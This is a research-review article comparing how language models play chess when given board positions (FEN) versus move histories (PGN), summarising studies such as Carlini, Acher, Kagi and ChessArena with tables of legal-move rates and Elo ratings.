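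In Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), models trained only on PGN made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Given enough games, a model can therefore learn to play almost entirely legally without receiving the board position. Adding the position could then prevent very few illegal moves, so the remaining difference between the two inputs is in the quality of the moves.

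Junkin and Nathanson also tested an older GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters that other researchers had trained on PGN. It lost every game against the weakest version of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. Junkin and Nathanson attribute this to short training (33,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for their own models), an unmodified tokenizer and an unstable training loss.

How often a model's moves are legal also depends on how closely the test games resemble its training games. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes an Othello model trained on the move lists of real games. When the test games consisted of random legal moves, the model's moves were legal 95% of the time on average, and only 88% of the time after 15 moves. A model that received the board would still have to apply the rules to unfamiliar positions, but it wouldn't have to reconstruct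 those positions first.

### How much of the gap comes from the board

The gap of 18 to 20 percentage points in how often the models choose the best move fits the argument that a model reading moves has to learn to track the board as well as choose a move. But no two of Junkin and Nathanson's models differ only in their input, so other differences may contribute to the gap.

The training targets may matter most. The position models always learned to give Stockfish's best move. The move model learned to predict every move in games between full-strength Stockfish as White and engines rated anywhere from 1200 to 3100 as Black. About half of the moves it learned from therefore came from mostly weaker players. This would explain why the model lost as Black, and may have hurt its play as White too. A model that read FEN but learned from the same mixture of moves might also have scored well below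 58%.

The test positions probably differed as well. ChessBench consists of individual positions from human games, without move histories, so the move model couldn't use them. Junkin and Nathanson refer to separate FEN and PGN test data. If positions from Stockfish's games are harder or easier than positions from human games, the shares of best moves aren't directly comparable. The Elo ratings avoid this problem because all the models played the same versions of Stockfish, but they still reflect the different training targets.

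Llama also had pretraining and a legal-move list, which the move model lacked, and it was much larger, with 1.3 billion parameters compared with about 50 million for the move model's design. Size and pretraining can't fully explain Llama's lead over the move model, since the bidirectional model had neither advantage and did slightly better than Llama. The bidirectional model is the closest match for the move model, with the same basic architecture and number of training steps, but it differs in attention, data and targets. Both position models learned from ChessBench, so comparing them with the move model doesn't separate the effect of the board from the effect of the data.

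Ruoss and colleagues' results show how much these other choices can matter. All their models read FEN. In experiments with models of about 9 million parameters, those trained to give Stockfish's best move chose it in 56.7% of new positions, compared with 63.0% for those trained to estimate the value of each possible move, which also had many more training examples. Increasing the number of layers from 4 to 16, with the number of parameters held constant, raised the share from 44.3% to 61.6%. This 17-point gain, with no change in input, is almost as large as the gap between Junkin and Nathanson's move model and Llama.

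Because a run took about three weeks, Junkin and Nathanson also trained each model only once and couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Random variation is unlikely to produce a gap of hundreds of Elo points, but differences in the data and targets could account for a large part of it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that positions are at least as good an input as moves for training a strong player, but poor evidence of how large any advantage is in Elo points.

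### The same puzzles as FEN and as PGN

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares training with FEN, with PGN and with both for each of two pretrained language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The models learned from Lichess chess puzzles through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues scored the move by its estimated chance of winning.

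All three inputs gave similar results, but this may not mean that the board makes no difference, because the models were weak at chess. In the main experiments, which used FEN, accuracy levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles, where a puzzle counts as solved only if the whole sequence of moves is correct. The network that scored their moves solves 95.4%.

Hwang and colleagues also tested how well the original models track the board. They gave each model a FEN and one to five moves and asked for the resulting FEN. Every model scored 0.0%. Requiring the whole FEN to be exact is strict, but a model that never succeeds after so few moves is unlikely to reconstruct a middlegame position from a full PGN. The PGN versions probably matched the accuracy of the FEN versions without reconstructing the board accurately, which suggests that neither version relied much on an accurate board.

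They could do so because the prompt also listed every legal move. Without the list, the models learned nothing meaningful from training on FEN. A list of moves in SAN also contains a good deal of information about the position, because SAN marks captures with x, checks with + and checkmates with #. In one published example, the list includes Qg7#, and the trained model picks it after a muddled analysis that places the enemy king in the centre of the board instead of the corner. If the models relied mainly on the list, it would hide any difference between FEN and PGN.

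The models did much worse when they used UCI notation for moves instead of SAN. Hwang and colleagues suspect that SAN is more common in the models' training text. UCI also lacks the marks for captures, checks and checkmates, so a list of moves in UCI would contain less explicit information about the position.

Two other differences help explain why Junkin and Nathanson's Llama learned so much more from FEN and a legal-move list. It trained for 200,000 steps, while Hwang and colleagues trained theirs for 150. Hwang and colleagues also kept FEN's digits for runs of empty squares in their prompts, whereas Junkin and Nathanson replaced those digits.

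A better experiment would change only the input, training the same architecture on the same games with the same target moves and no legal-move list. The data already exist, since Walker and Lyons pair the move sequences of 10 million games with the full position after every ply.

### What models that read only positions miss

Ruoss and colleagues showed that a model can become strong at chess without any move history. For each legal move, their largest model reads a FEN and the move and estimates the chance of winning. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs there. Because the software offers the model only legal moves, these results don't show whether reading a board prevents illegal ones.

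One problem with the missing history when the models played full games was that a model that reads only FEN can't tell when a move would cause a draw by threefold repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a check outside the network that sets a move's estimated chance of winning to 50% if the move would make a position occur for the third time. This keeps the model from accidentally drawing a game it is winning, but the model still can't plan several moves ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

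The other problem arose in positions that were already won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the model did not learn to prefer the faster one. In a game against a human, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves by playing a knight to h6, but it played the knight to d6, which forced checkmate in five. On the next turn it had no information about which plan it had started, so it could switch to another. Prolonging games this way gave it more chances to blunder or draw. To address this, when the model estimated a chance of winning above 99% for each of its top five moves and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

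Move history could help with this second problem by showing the model its earlier moves. But the underlying cause is the training target, and a target that rewarded faster checkmates would favor moves that make progress, even in a model given only positions.

Move history has a clearer benefit when the aim is to predict what a person will play. *Otter* (2026) compares versions of one model on 1.1 million positions from human games. Given the board and the players' skill level, the model predicted the human's move 47.61% of the time. Adding the move history raised this to 52.85%, although the history doesn't affect which moves are legal and very rarely affects which is best. People follow plans from one move to the next, and earlier moves give clues to those plans. The gain doesn't mean the model would win more games, because predicting a blunder counts as much as predicting a good move.

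## Early chat and completion models: move transcripts against boards

General-purpose language models learned chess from the game records and chess writing in their training text. Between 2020 and 2024, people tested them mostly with move lists, and the best results came from lists formatted like a PGN file. The models often did badly when given FEN or a drawn board, the opposite of what experiments with specially trained models would suggest.

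### GPT-2 and games retold in English

In *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on about 23,000 games. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. Hobbyists had already done this with plain PGN, and their models played openings surprisingly well but made many errors. Feldman and Bucchiarone suspected that PGN was too unlike ordinary language, so they used a program to rewrite each game as English sentences, such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4." This wording gives the piece and both squares, so the model has less to work out than with SAN or UCI notation.

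They then gave the model eight short prompts, such as "In move 20", and collected about 155,000 moves from the text it produced. The mix of pieces was close to that in human games. Pawns made 32.9% of the model's moves and 26.2% of human moves, bishops 12.4% and 15.0%, and kings 12.8% and 12.5%. The model never named a square off the board, but it occasionally moved a piece illegally.

This test of legality is lenient because a passage that begins "In move 20" has no earlier game behind it, and so no full position to check the move against. The researchers' program checked each move against the movement rules for its piece. A rook move from a1 to a5 follows those rules even if, in a real game, a pawn would stand on a2. The results show that GPT-2 learned how pieces usually move, but not that it could track a board.

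### A completion model that played from PGN

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model. Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that it played at about 1800 Elo when given the opening lines of a PGN file and the moves so far. It beat a version of Stockfish that Slatton put at 1700 and lost to one at 2000. Slatton had earlier tried to get GPT-4, a chat model, to play by giving it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason in writing. GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looks only one ply ahead. Someone replied that Slatton should drop all of that and stay close to a pure list of moves.

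Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used the same approach. The header of Carlini's prompt named Kasparov as White and Carlsen as Black, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and recorded the game as a draw. Below it came the moves so far, breaking off where the model had to move. For White's third move in the Ruy Lopez, that line would be:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

Carlini saw no illegal move in at least a few thousand.

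The most detailed figures come from Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, who ran several OpenAI models against weakened versions of Stockfish and ended a game at the first answer that was not a legal move:

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 70 (16%) |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 51 (98%) |
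| gpt-4 | Chat | 94 | 30 (32%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 28 (93%) |

The 16% figure makes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct look much less reliable than it was. In 53 of the 70 games, the model wrote all or the beginning of "1-0", the PGN code for a win by White. In another six, it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, and in five it began a comment. Only six answers were readable moves that broke the rules, which is 1.4% of games and about one in 3,800 of the 23,066 moves. Carlini's run of a few thousand legal moves is unsurprising at that rate.

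The model gave almost all of its "1-0" answers in games it played as Black. Acher considered whether it was resigning, which is consistent with Stockfish's analysis that White was clearly winning in 44 of the 48 games Acher checked. But the header of Acher's prompt also gave the result as 1-0, so a text predictor could be expected to write "1-0" once White was winning. Carlini's header gave the result as a draw, which may be why the problem didn't come up there.

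Most of gpt-4's illegal answers were real moves that the position didn't allow. It gave illegal answers more than 20 times as often per move as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, even though Acher's software repaired incomplete promotions for gpt-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It also played much worse, at about 1300 to 1370 Elo, compared with about 1750 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Memorised openings don't explain the success of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, and the model gave an illegal answer in only two. The model's games against Stockfish averaged 50 moves, and the longest ran to 174. At those lengths, a whole game is unlikely to match one in the training data.

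### The same position reached by an unlikely route

Carlini also wanted to test the model on Lichess puzzles, which give only a FEN and the solution. He reported that the model played well only when given the full text of a game, so he matched several thousand puzzles to the games they came from and used the PGN instead.

For some puzzles, Carlini then used a program to find another legal sequence of moves that led to the same position. These sequences look absurd; for example, a player might promote a pawn to a knight and immediately give it away. With such a history, the model solved only half as many puzzles as with the real one.

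Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and so predicted a weak move, or that the strange moves may have made it lose track of the pieces. An illegal move and a bad legal one both fail the puzzle, so Carlini's scores don't show which explanation is right. Acher found few illegal answers in games with random openings, which favours the first explanation, but ten random moves are less disruptive than a whole game of them. Walker and Lyons found far more tracking errors in random games than in human ones, which favours the second.

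Either way, the loss comes from the history. A model given only the FEN would get almost the same input for both versions of a puzzle, so an odd history could hardly affect its answer. But the model would have to be good at reading FEN, and few general models were in 2023.

### Chat models given a board

ChatGPT users tried using board positions early on, usually because the model had started to make illegal moves. In one 2023 game, GPT-3.5 was supposed to keep a FEN up to date as it played. It had trouble with the FEN from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7 and made many more from about move 13. Another user gave GPT-4 the FEN and had it draw the board as well, but it still struggled to identify which squares a knight attacked. These are single games, and in the GPT-3.5 game the model wrote the FEN itself, so it may have failed at updating the board rather than at using it.

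A larger test came from the search company Kagi. For Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), ten models each answered the same 1,000 Lichess puzzles, given in FEN:

| Model | Solved | Illegal | Adjusted Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% | 1790 |
| gpt-4-turbo-preview | 22.9% | 16.3% | 1144 |
| gpt-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% | 1047 |
| claude-3-opus | 7.2% | 46.4% | 521 |
| claude-3-haiku | 3.8% | 59.0% | 363 |
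| claude-3-sonnet | 2.3% | 66.3% | 286 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.3% | 68.3% | 269 |
| claude-instant-1.2 | 1.0% | 70.7% | 245 |
| mistral-large | 0.4% | 81.3% | 149 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 0.9% | 83.2% | 136 |

Six of the ten models gave illegal moves more than half the time. An eleventh, gemini-1.5-pro, has no score because it did not reply with just a move. The Elo column includes a penalty for illegal moves, and Kagi recommends it only for rough comparisons between the models.

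Kagi's published sample prompt asks for White's best move, but its FEN has Black to move, with the black king in check. The Lichess puzzle files give the position one ply before the puzzle starts, which may explain the mismatch. If the real prompts had it too, it could have caused some of the illegal answers. It can't have ruined most of the puzzles, though, since gpt-4o solved half of them.

A high illegal-move rate can also mean either that the model misread the FEN or that it read the FEN correctly and misapplied the rules. *ChessArena* (2025) comes closer to separating these errors with a prompt that gives the model a FEN and one square, then asks which piece stands there and which legal moves it has.

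Kagi's figures describe models from early 2024, and the best models improved quickly. OpenAI's gpt-4o solved more than twice as many puzzles as gpt-4-turbo-preview. Saplin writes in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that by September 2025, reasoning models such as GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com.

### Laying out the same moves differently

The chat format may explain the poor results of chat models. Acher sent gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo each move as a separate message, so the prompt contained no continuous game record.

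*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) tested how prompt format affects the moves of one chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, in games cut off at random points. Some prompts gave the moves so far in a single block of SAN, while others alternated them between the user's messages and the model's. Among the prompts that nearly always drew a readable move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, given a PGN, made errors in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black.

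Fine-tuning on good moves brought the single-block prompts to nearly the same level, but the alternating messages remained worse. No fine-tuned version of the chat model matched the completion model on legality. Both layouts contain the same moves in the same notation, so the difference between them can't come from missing information about the board. A poor layout can handicap either boards or moves, and so distort a comparison of the two.

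The best chat prompts and the completion model showed no statistically significant difference in move quality. That comparison covers only positions where none of the compared versions made an illegal move, which tends to exclude harder positions.

### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played a range of models against Stockfish, giving them move lists as input. Nearly all played terribly, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was again the exception. The test provides little evidence about illegal moves, because Dynomight's software allowed the open models to produce only legal moves and gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries before it substituted a random move. A reader of Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) objected that this was not a fair measure of a model's strength.

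A week later, Dynomight published a second round of experiments, which Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises. Two changes to the prompt had the largest effect, and with them GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct:

- **Worked examples.** Dynomight added three short game records, each followed by a valid next move. This alone improved play greatly.
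- **Repeating the game.** The model had to write out all the previous moves before adding its own.

Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found those results less convincing than the prompting results. A commenter on Dynomight's first post cited an OpenAI employee's tweet as evidence that 100 training examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That conflicts with the 2024 fine-tuning study, in which a gap in move legality remained.

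The examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of text to produce. It is less obvious why repeating the game should help, since the moves are already in the prompt. Willison describes the repetition as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board. The model computes new activations for each repeated move, and this extra computation could help it track the position more accurately.

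But copying the moves is different from writing out the board after every ply, because a copied move stores no new result for the next step to use. Repeating the game doubles the length of the input but adds no layers to the transformer, so the theoretical limits on tracking still apply.

A more likely explanation is that repeating the moves counteracts the effect of the chat format. When the model chooses a move, the text just before its answer is an unbroken game record that it wrote itself, much like the records in its training data. Predicting the next move is then close to the task that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct performs. One could test this by having the model repeat the moves in an unusual notation, which would keep the extra computation but remove the familiar format.

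### Familiar notation and chat tuning

Willison attributes the success of OpenAI's models to their training data. In a December 2023 paper, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI has not described the data for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the model's estimated strength of about 1750 to 1800 would be consistent with similar data. Training data may also explain why text-davinci-003, a completion model given the same kind of PGN prompt, made illegal moves in nearly every game.

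Familiarity would explain the trouble with FEN too. Training on millions of game records gives a model practice at predicting the next move from a record, but a FEN on a web page is seldom followed by a good move in SAN. FEN itself is not rare, since the Lichess puzzle file alone had 3.5 million lines of it in 2023. But the moves in that file are in UCI notation, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the file their models were trained on.

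An ordinary language model can learn to convert moves to a board if it is trained on the task. ChessGPT, a 2023 project, trained language models on game records and writing about chess. The training data included exercises in converting PGN and UCI move lists to FEN, and the models learned to do this with high accuracy. By comparison, the general models that Hwang and colleagues tested scored zero on a similar task with at most five moves. The ChessGPT project did not train one model on FEN alone and another on PGN alone, so it doesn't show which input leads to better play. Also, a model that can write out the board on request may not use it when it picks a move.

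Training data alone can't explain the results, because GPT-4 was trained on the games and still played badly as a chat model. Its poor play fits the effect of chat formatting and chat tuning. But chat tuning doesn't seem to be a general cause of bad chess. *Rauno's Shortform* points out that in other model families, Dynomight found a much smaller gap between chat models and base models, which have had no chat training. If those base models were already weak at chess, chat tuning had little skill to reduce.

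If a chat model does worse with a FEN than with moves, the plausible causes are that the model is unfamiliar with FEN and that FEN is hard to read. The chat format cannot explain the difference, since it is the same in both cases.

Whether chat models really did worse with a FEN is harder to establish than the anecdotes suggest. Slatton's contrast between GPT-4 with board descriptions and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with PGN changes the model, its tuning and the input all at once. Results for the same model from different tests are somewhat better evidence:

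| Model | Illegal answers from FEN (Kagi) | Illegal answers from moves |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.3% of puzzles | About 5% to 25% of positions, depending on the prompt (2024 fine-tuning study) |
| gpt-4 | 18.3% of puzzles | 0.66% of moves (Acher) |

Both gaps are large and favour the move history. But puzzles contain many checks and pins, which leave fewer legal moves, while whole games include many easy opening moves. The prompts also differed, and OpenAI updated the models behind these names from time to time. It is therefore unknown how much of each gap is due to the FEN.

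A commenter on Dynomight's first post recalled the opposite result, that models had done much better with the current board than with only a list of moves, especially when they had no room to reason before answering. The Twitter user kenshin9000_, who prompted GPT models with both in 2023, said that including the history helped. Neither gave figures. Settling the question requires giving one model the same positions in both forms, with the same instructions and answer notation, as researchers later did with models from 2025.

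## The same positions shown as a board and as a list of moves

*ChessArena* is the published work closest to such a test. Researchers at Nanjing University, Baidu and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China released it in 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. They gave language models the same 1,000 positions twice, once as a FEN and once as a record of moves without a board, and each time asked for one move in UCI notation.

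The positions come from games that language models played against each other. About a quarter are from early in the game, nearly half from the middle and the rest from late in the game. In the version without a board, which the researchers call blindfold mode, the game is laid out as a conversation. The moves of the model's own side appear as its earlier replies, the opponent's moves are user messages, and the last message asks for the best move. The conversations average 47 exchanges, or about 94 plies, compared with 69 plies for Walker and Lyons's human games.

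The FEN version may have included some move history as well as the board. According to the description of the set-up, models also received the last ten moves, because games without them often ended in draws by repetition, but the prompt printed in the appendix contains only the FEN. Ten moves are too few to reconstruct most of these positions, so any effect on the comparison is probably small.

All the models date from 2025. Four are reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking), which could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The researchers ran the others without long reasoning and limited them to 4,096 tokens, which still left room for a few paragraphs of analysis.

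### Legal moves and good moves

These are the results without a legal-move list. A top move is one of the three that Stockfish rated highest. Both measures are shares of all answers. The board result for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the *ChessArena* project page.

| Model | Legal, from board | Legal, from moves | Top move, from board | Top move, from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
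| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 78.5% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% | 16.9% | 13.7% |

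All four reasoning models made fewer legal moves without the board, with drops ranging from 11 points for o3 to 47 for Doubao. None of the other five models did worse. Three improved by 9 to 14 points, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed by less than about 4 points, which could be chance with 1,000 positions. R1 and V3, the two oldest DeepSeek models tested, show the contrast best because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. R1 was 18 points ahead of V3 with the board and 34 points behind without it.

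GPT-4.1 made legal moves at about the same rate from either input, but its share of top moves fell from 29.3% with the board to 20.2% without it, far more than chance would explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B found about as many top moves from either input, although more of their moves were legal without the board.

Dividing the top-move rate by the legal rate gives the share of legal moves that were top moves. For GPT-4.1 this share fell from 41% with the board to 28% with only the move history, for Gemini from 47% to 31%, for o3 from 63% to 50% and for Doubao from 40% to 30%. It also fell for the other five models, but mostly by amounts small enough to be chance. So no model chose better among its legal moves when it had only the history, including the models that broke the rules less often. The comparison isn't exact, because each model gave legal moves in different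 positions depending on the input.

A program that picks legal moves at random finds a top move 14.8% of the time. R1 and Doubao scored lower than that without the board because more than half of their answers weren't legal moves.

### Rebuilding the board

The researchers read the models' answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board from the list of moves before choosing a move, and had the most trouble in long conversations. In a published example with more than 80 earlier messages, Doubao started to list each white knight's route, then wrote the same trip between f7 and h8 over and over.

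The length of the conversations supports this account. The published counts average about 94, twice the 47 exchanges reported elsewhere in the paper, so they probably count single messages, which is roughly one per ply:

| Model | Average count when the answer was legal | Average count when it failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 70 | 112 | +42 |
| o3 | 88 | 129 | +41 |
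| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 112 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 105 | +17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 | 94 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94 | 88 | -6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96 | 86 | -10 |

The reasoning models failed in much longer games than the ones they handled. Either a buildup of errors as they update a written board or a lack of room could explain this. Writing all 64 squares after each of 112 plies takes about 7,200 symbols, which fits within 16,384 tokens but doesn't leave much for rechecking or choosing a move. The legal rate counts an unfinished answer as a failure, and the published results for the 1,000 positions don't separate unfinished answers from illegal moves. Some of the 38-point and 47-point losses may therefore be due to unfinished answers.

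In a separate test, R1 and Doubao had to write out the position from the move history in 100 of the conversations. R1 was right in 5% of cases and Doubao in 1%. The paper doesn't say how the answers were scored, but it mentions that many had the wrong move number. If an answer had to match the whole FEN, a correct board with a wrong move number would have failed, and the scores would understate how well the models tracked the pieces. They probably do to some extent, because R1 gave a legal move 44.6% of the time, though finding a legal move requires knowing only part of the board. With 100 positions, the difference between 5% and 1% is weak evidence that R1 was better. The researchers didn't run this test on o3, the model most likely to pass it.

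### Continuing the transcript

GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly skipped the reconstruction. According to the researchers, these models instead continued from the last move in the conversation. In the example Doubao failed on, White's most recent move was f1h3, and GPT-4.1 moved the same piece again, answering h3e6 without any analysis.

This shortcut often produces a legal move because the piece that has just moved is the easiest one to track. After f1h3, the piece on h3 must be a bishop or a queen, unless the opponent has just captured it. Another diagonal move by that piece is legal unless something blocks it or it would leave the king in check. The model only has to look up one earlier move instead of reconstructing the full board, whether at ply 20 or ply 120. But moving the same piece again is often not the best choice. The shortcut would therefore explain how GPT-4.1 kept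 its legal rate while finding far fewer top moves.

The flat message counts for these models fit the same explanation but don't prove it, because a model that was tracking the board could also produce them. Long histories are harder to track, but late positions have fewer pieces and are easier in other ways, so the two effects could cancel out. Across all of ChessArena's games, illegal moves fell from 5.4% of answers in the first stretch of the game to under 2% in the last stretches.

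Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell in between. In the same example, it worked out that White had a rook or queen on e7 and a bishop on h3 and that Black's king was on a6, but it did not place the other pieces. It then chose e7a7 as a possible checkmate. That move puts the piece next to Black's king, which can take it unless another white piece guards a7, and the partial board was not enough to determine whether one did.

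The layout of the conversation may have encouraged the shortcut. Before GPT-4.1 answers, the conversation already contains dozens of replies attributed to it, each a bare move, and its answer is a bare move too. The instructions allowed it to reason at any length, but the earlier replies set a pattern of answering without reasoning. Familiarity with game records in the training data could also encourage bare moves.

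A fairer comparison for these models may therefore be with ChessArena's bullet mode, in which they received the FEN and had to answer with nothing but a move. Two of them made clearly more legal moves this way than when they could write an analysis first:

| Model | Board, analysis allowed | Board, move only | Moves, analysis allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
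| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 56.3% | 66.0% |

Compared with board results where the models answered with only a move, the advantage of the move history shrinks from 9 points to 2 for Claude and from 11 to 6 for Qwen. DeepSeek-V3 still does 12 points better with the move history. Much of Claude's apparent gain from the move history thus seems to arise because writing an analysis made its play from a FEN less reliable.

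### Reading a board without applying the rules

The shortcut explains how a model can do without the board, but the single-square test in *ChessArena* explains why having the board helped these models so little. In that test, a model uses a FEN to name the piece on a square and list its legal moves. The test covered 200 squares, including some that were empty or held a piece of the side not to move, where the right answer was no moves.

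| Model | Piece identified | Listed moves that were legal | Legal moves that were listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
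| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Claude could name the piece on a given square 98% of the time, but it chose a legal move from a FEN in only 68% of positions. It mostly struggled to work out where pieces can go, and a board doesn't help with that. The reasoning models could identify pieces and work out their moves, so the board removed the only hard step left before choosing a move, which was reconstructing the position. A board therefore helps most when a model can apply the rules reliably but can't reliably reconstruct the position, which fits the split in the main results.

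Training can teach a small model to make legal moves from a FEN. Qwen3-8B initially did so 9.8% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on chess text and on good moves by stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning. Its rate of legal moves rose to 87.6%, though they didn't test it without a board.

### Full games

In ChessArena's full games, a model that gave an illegal or unreadable answer could try again up to five times before it forfeited. The percentages below are shares of all attempts, so one difficult position can add several illegal answers. Only three models played without a legal-move list under both inputs:

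| Model | Input | Rating | Rating deviation | Games | Illegal | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Board | 1948 | 78 | 28 | 1.6% | 51.1% |
| o3 | Moves | 1636 | 115 | 16 | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Board | 1743 | 66 | 36 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Moves | 1276 | 90 | 24 | 39.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Board | 1623 | 50 | 106 | 18.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Moves | 1237 | 160 | 8 | 34.6% | 2.8% |

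Doubao gives the clearest result. Without the board, its illegal-move rate was more than four times as high and its rating was 467 points lower, well beyond the uncertainty in the two ratings. Few of its blindfold answers were unreadable, so in these games it was making illegal moves rather than running out of output space. But the games were short, and its 23 losses came after 15 moves on average, long before the output limit would matter most.

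In full games, GPT-4.1 also made many more illegal moves without the board. This conflicts with the results on the 1,000 single positions, where its rate of legal moves stayed steady. The full-game figure comes from only eight games, all of which GPT-4.1 lost, and retries may have inflated it. The single positions are better evidence of how often the model plays legal moves.

The ratings for o3 are misleading because the 312-point gap between them reflects its opponents more than the board. It won all 16 of its blindfold games, 15 of them by forfeit, and its rating stayed low only because beating weak opponents earns few points. With the board, it played eight of its 28 games against Maia-1100, a program trained to play like a human amateur, and won none of those eight. Its illegal-move rate was low under both inputs, probably because the blindfold games ended after 19 moves on average. Its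 failures on the single positions came in much longer games.

Using the legal rate instead would reverse the comparison for o3 because of its unreadable answers. Only 47.3% of its attempts with the board were legal moves, compared with 90.6% without it. More than half of its attempts with the board didn't follow the required answer format, although a later try usually did. This problem didn't occur on the 1,000 single positions, where 98.0% of its answers from the board were legal.

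Doubao and GPT-4.1 both ranked below the random player when they had neither a board nor a list of moves. The random player was rated 1524 and won 87 of its 91 victories by forfeit, so at this level making only legal moves was enough to win many games.

### What a legal-move list gives away

In most of ChessArena's games, the prompt listed every legal move, because many of the models couldn't play without the list. This affects the comparison between boards and move histories, because the list reveals where some of the pieces are. In the Ruy Lopez position, Black's list includes c6a5, c6b4, c6b8, c6d4 and c6e7, and only a knight moves like that. It also includes f8e7, f8d6, f8c5, f8b4 and f8a3, so the piece on f8 moves diagonally and has a clear path. The list omits the rook on h8 and the bishop on c8, which can't move, and it doesn't directly show any of White's pieces.

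The list also shows which moves the rules allow. In the earlier game with the pinned knight, it would contain g8e7 and no move from c6, so a model could avoid the illegal Nd4 without information about the pin, the bishop or the open diagonal.

With the list, every reasoning model made legal moves at least 94.7% of the time from the move history, and 99.4% or more from the board. Doubao's legality gap shrank from 47 points to 2. The ratings moved closer together as well:

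| Model, with a legal-move list | Rating from board | Rating from moves | Illegal, from board | Illegal, from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1830 (60 games) | 1687 (24 games) | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 (182 games) | 1699 (60 games) | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1654 (74 games) | 1625 (30 games) | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 (174 games) | 1437 (24 games) | 0.5% | 9.4% |

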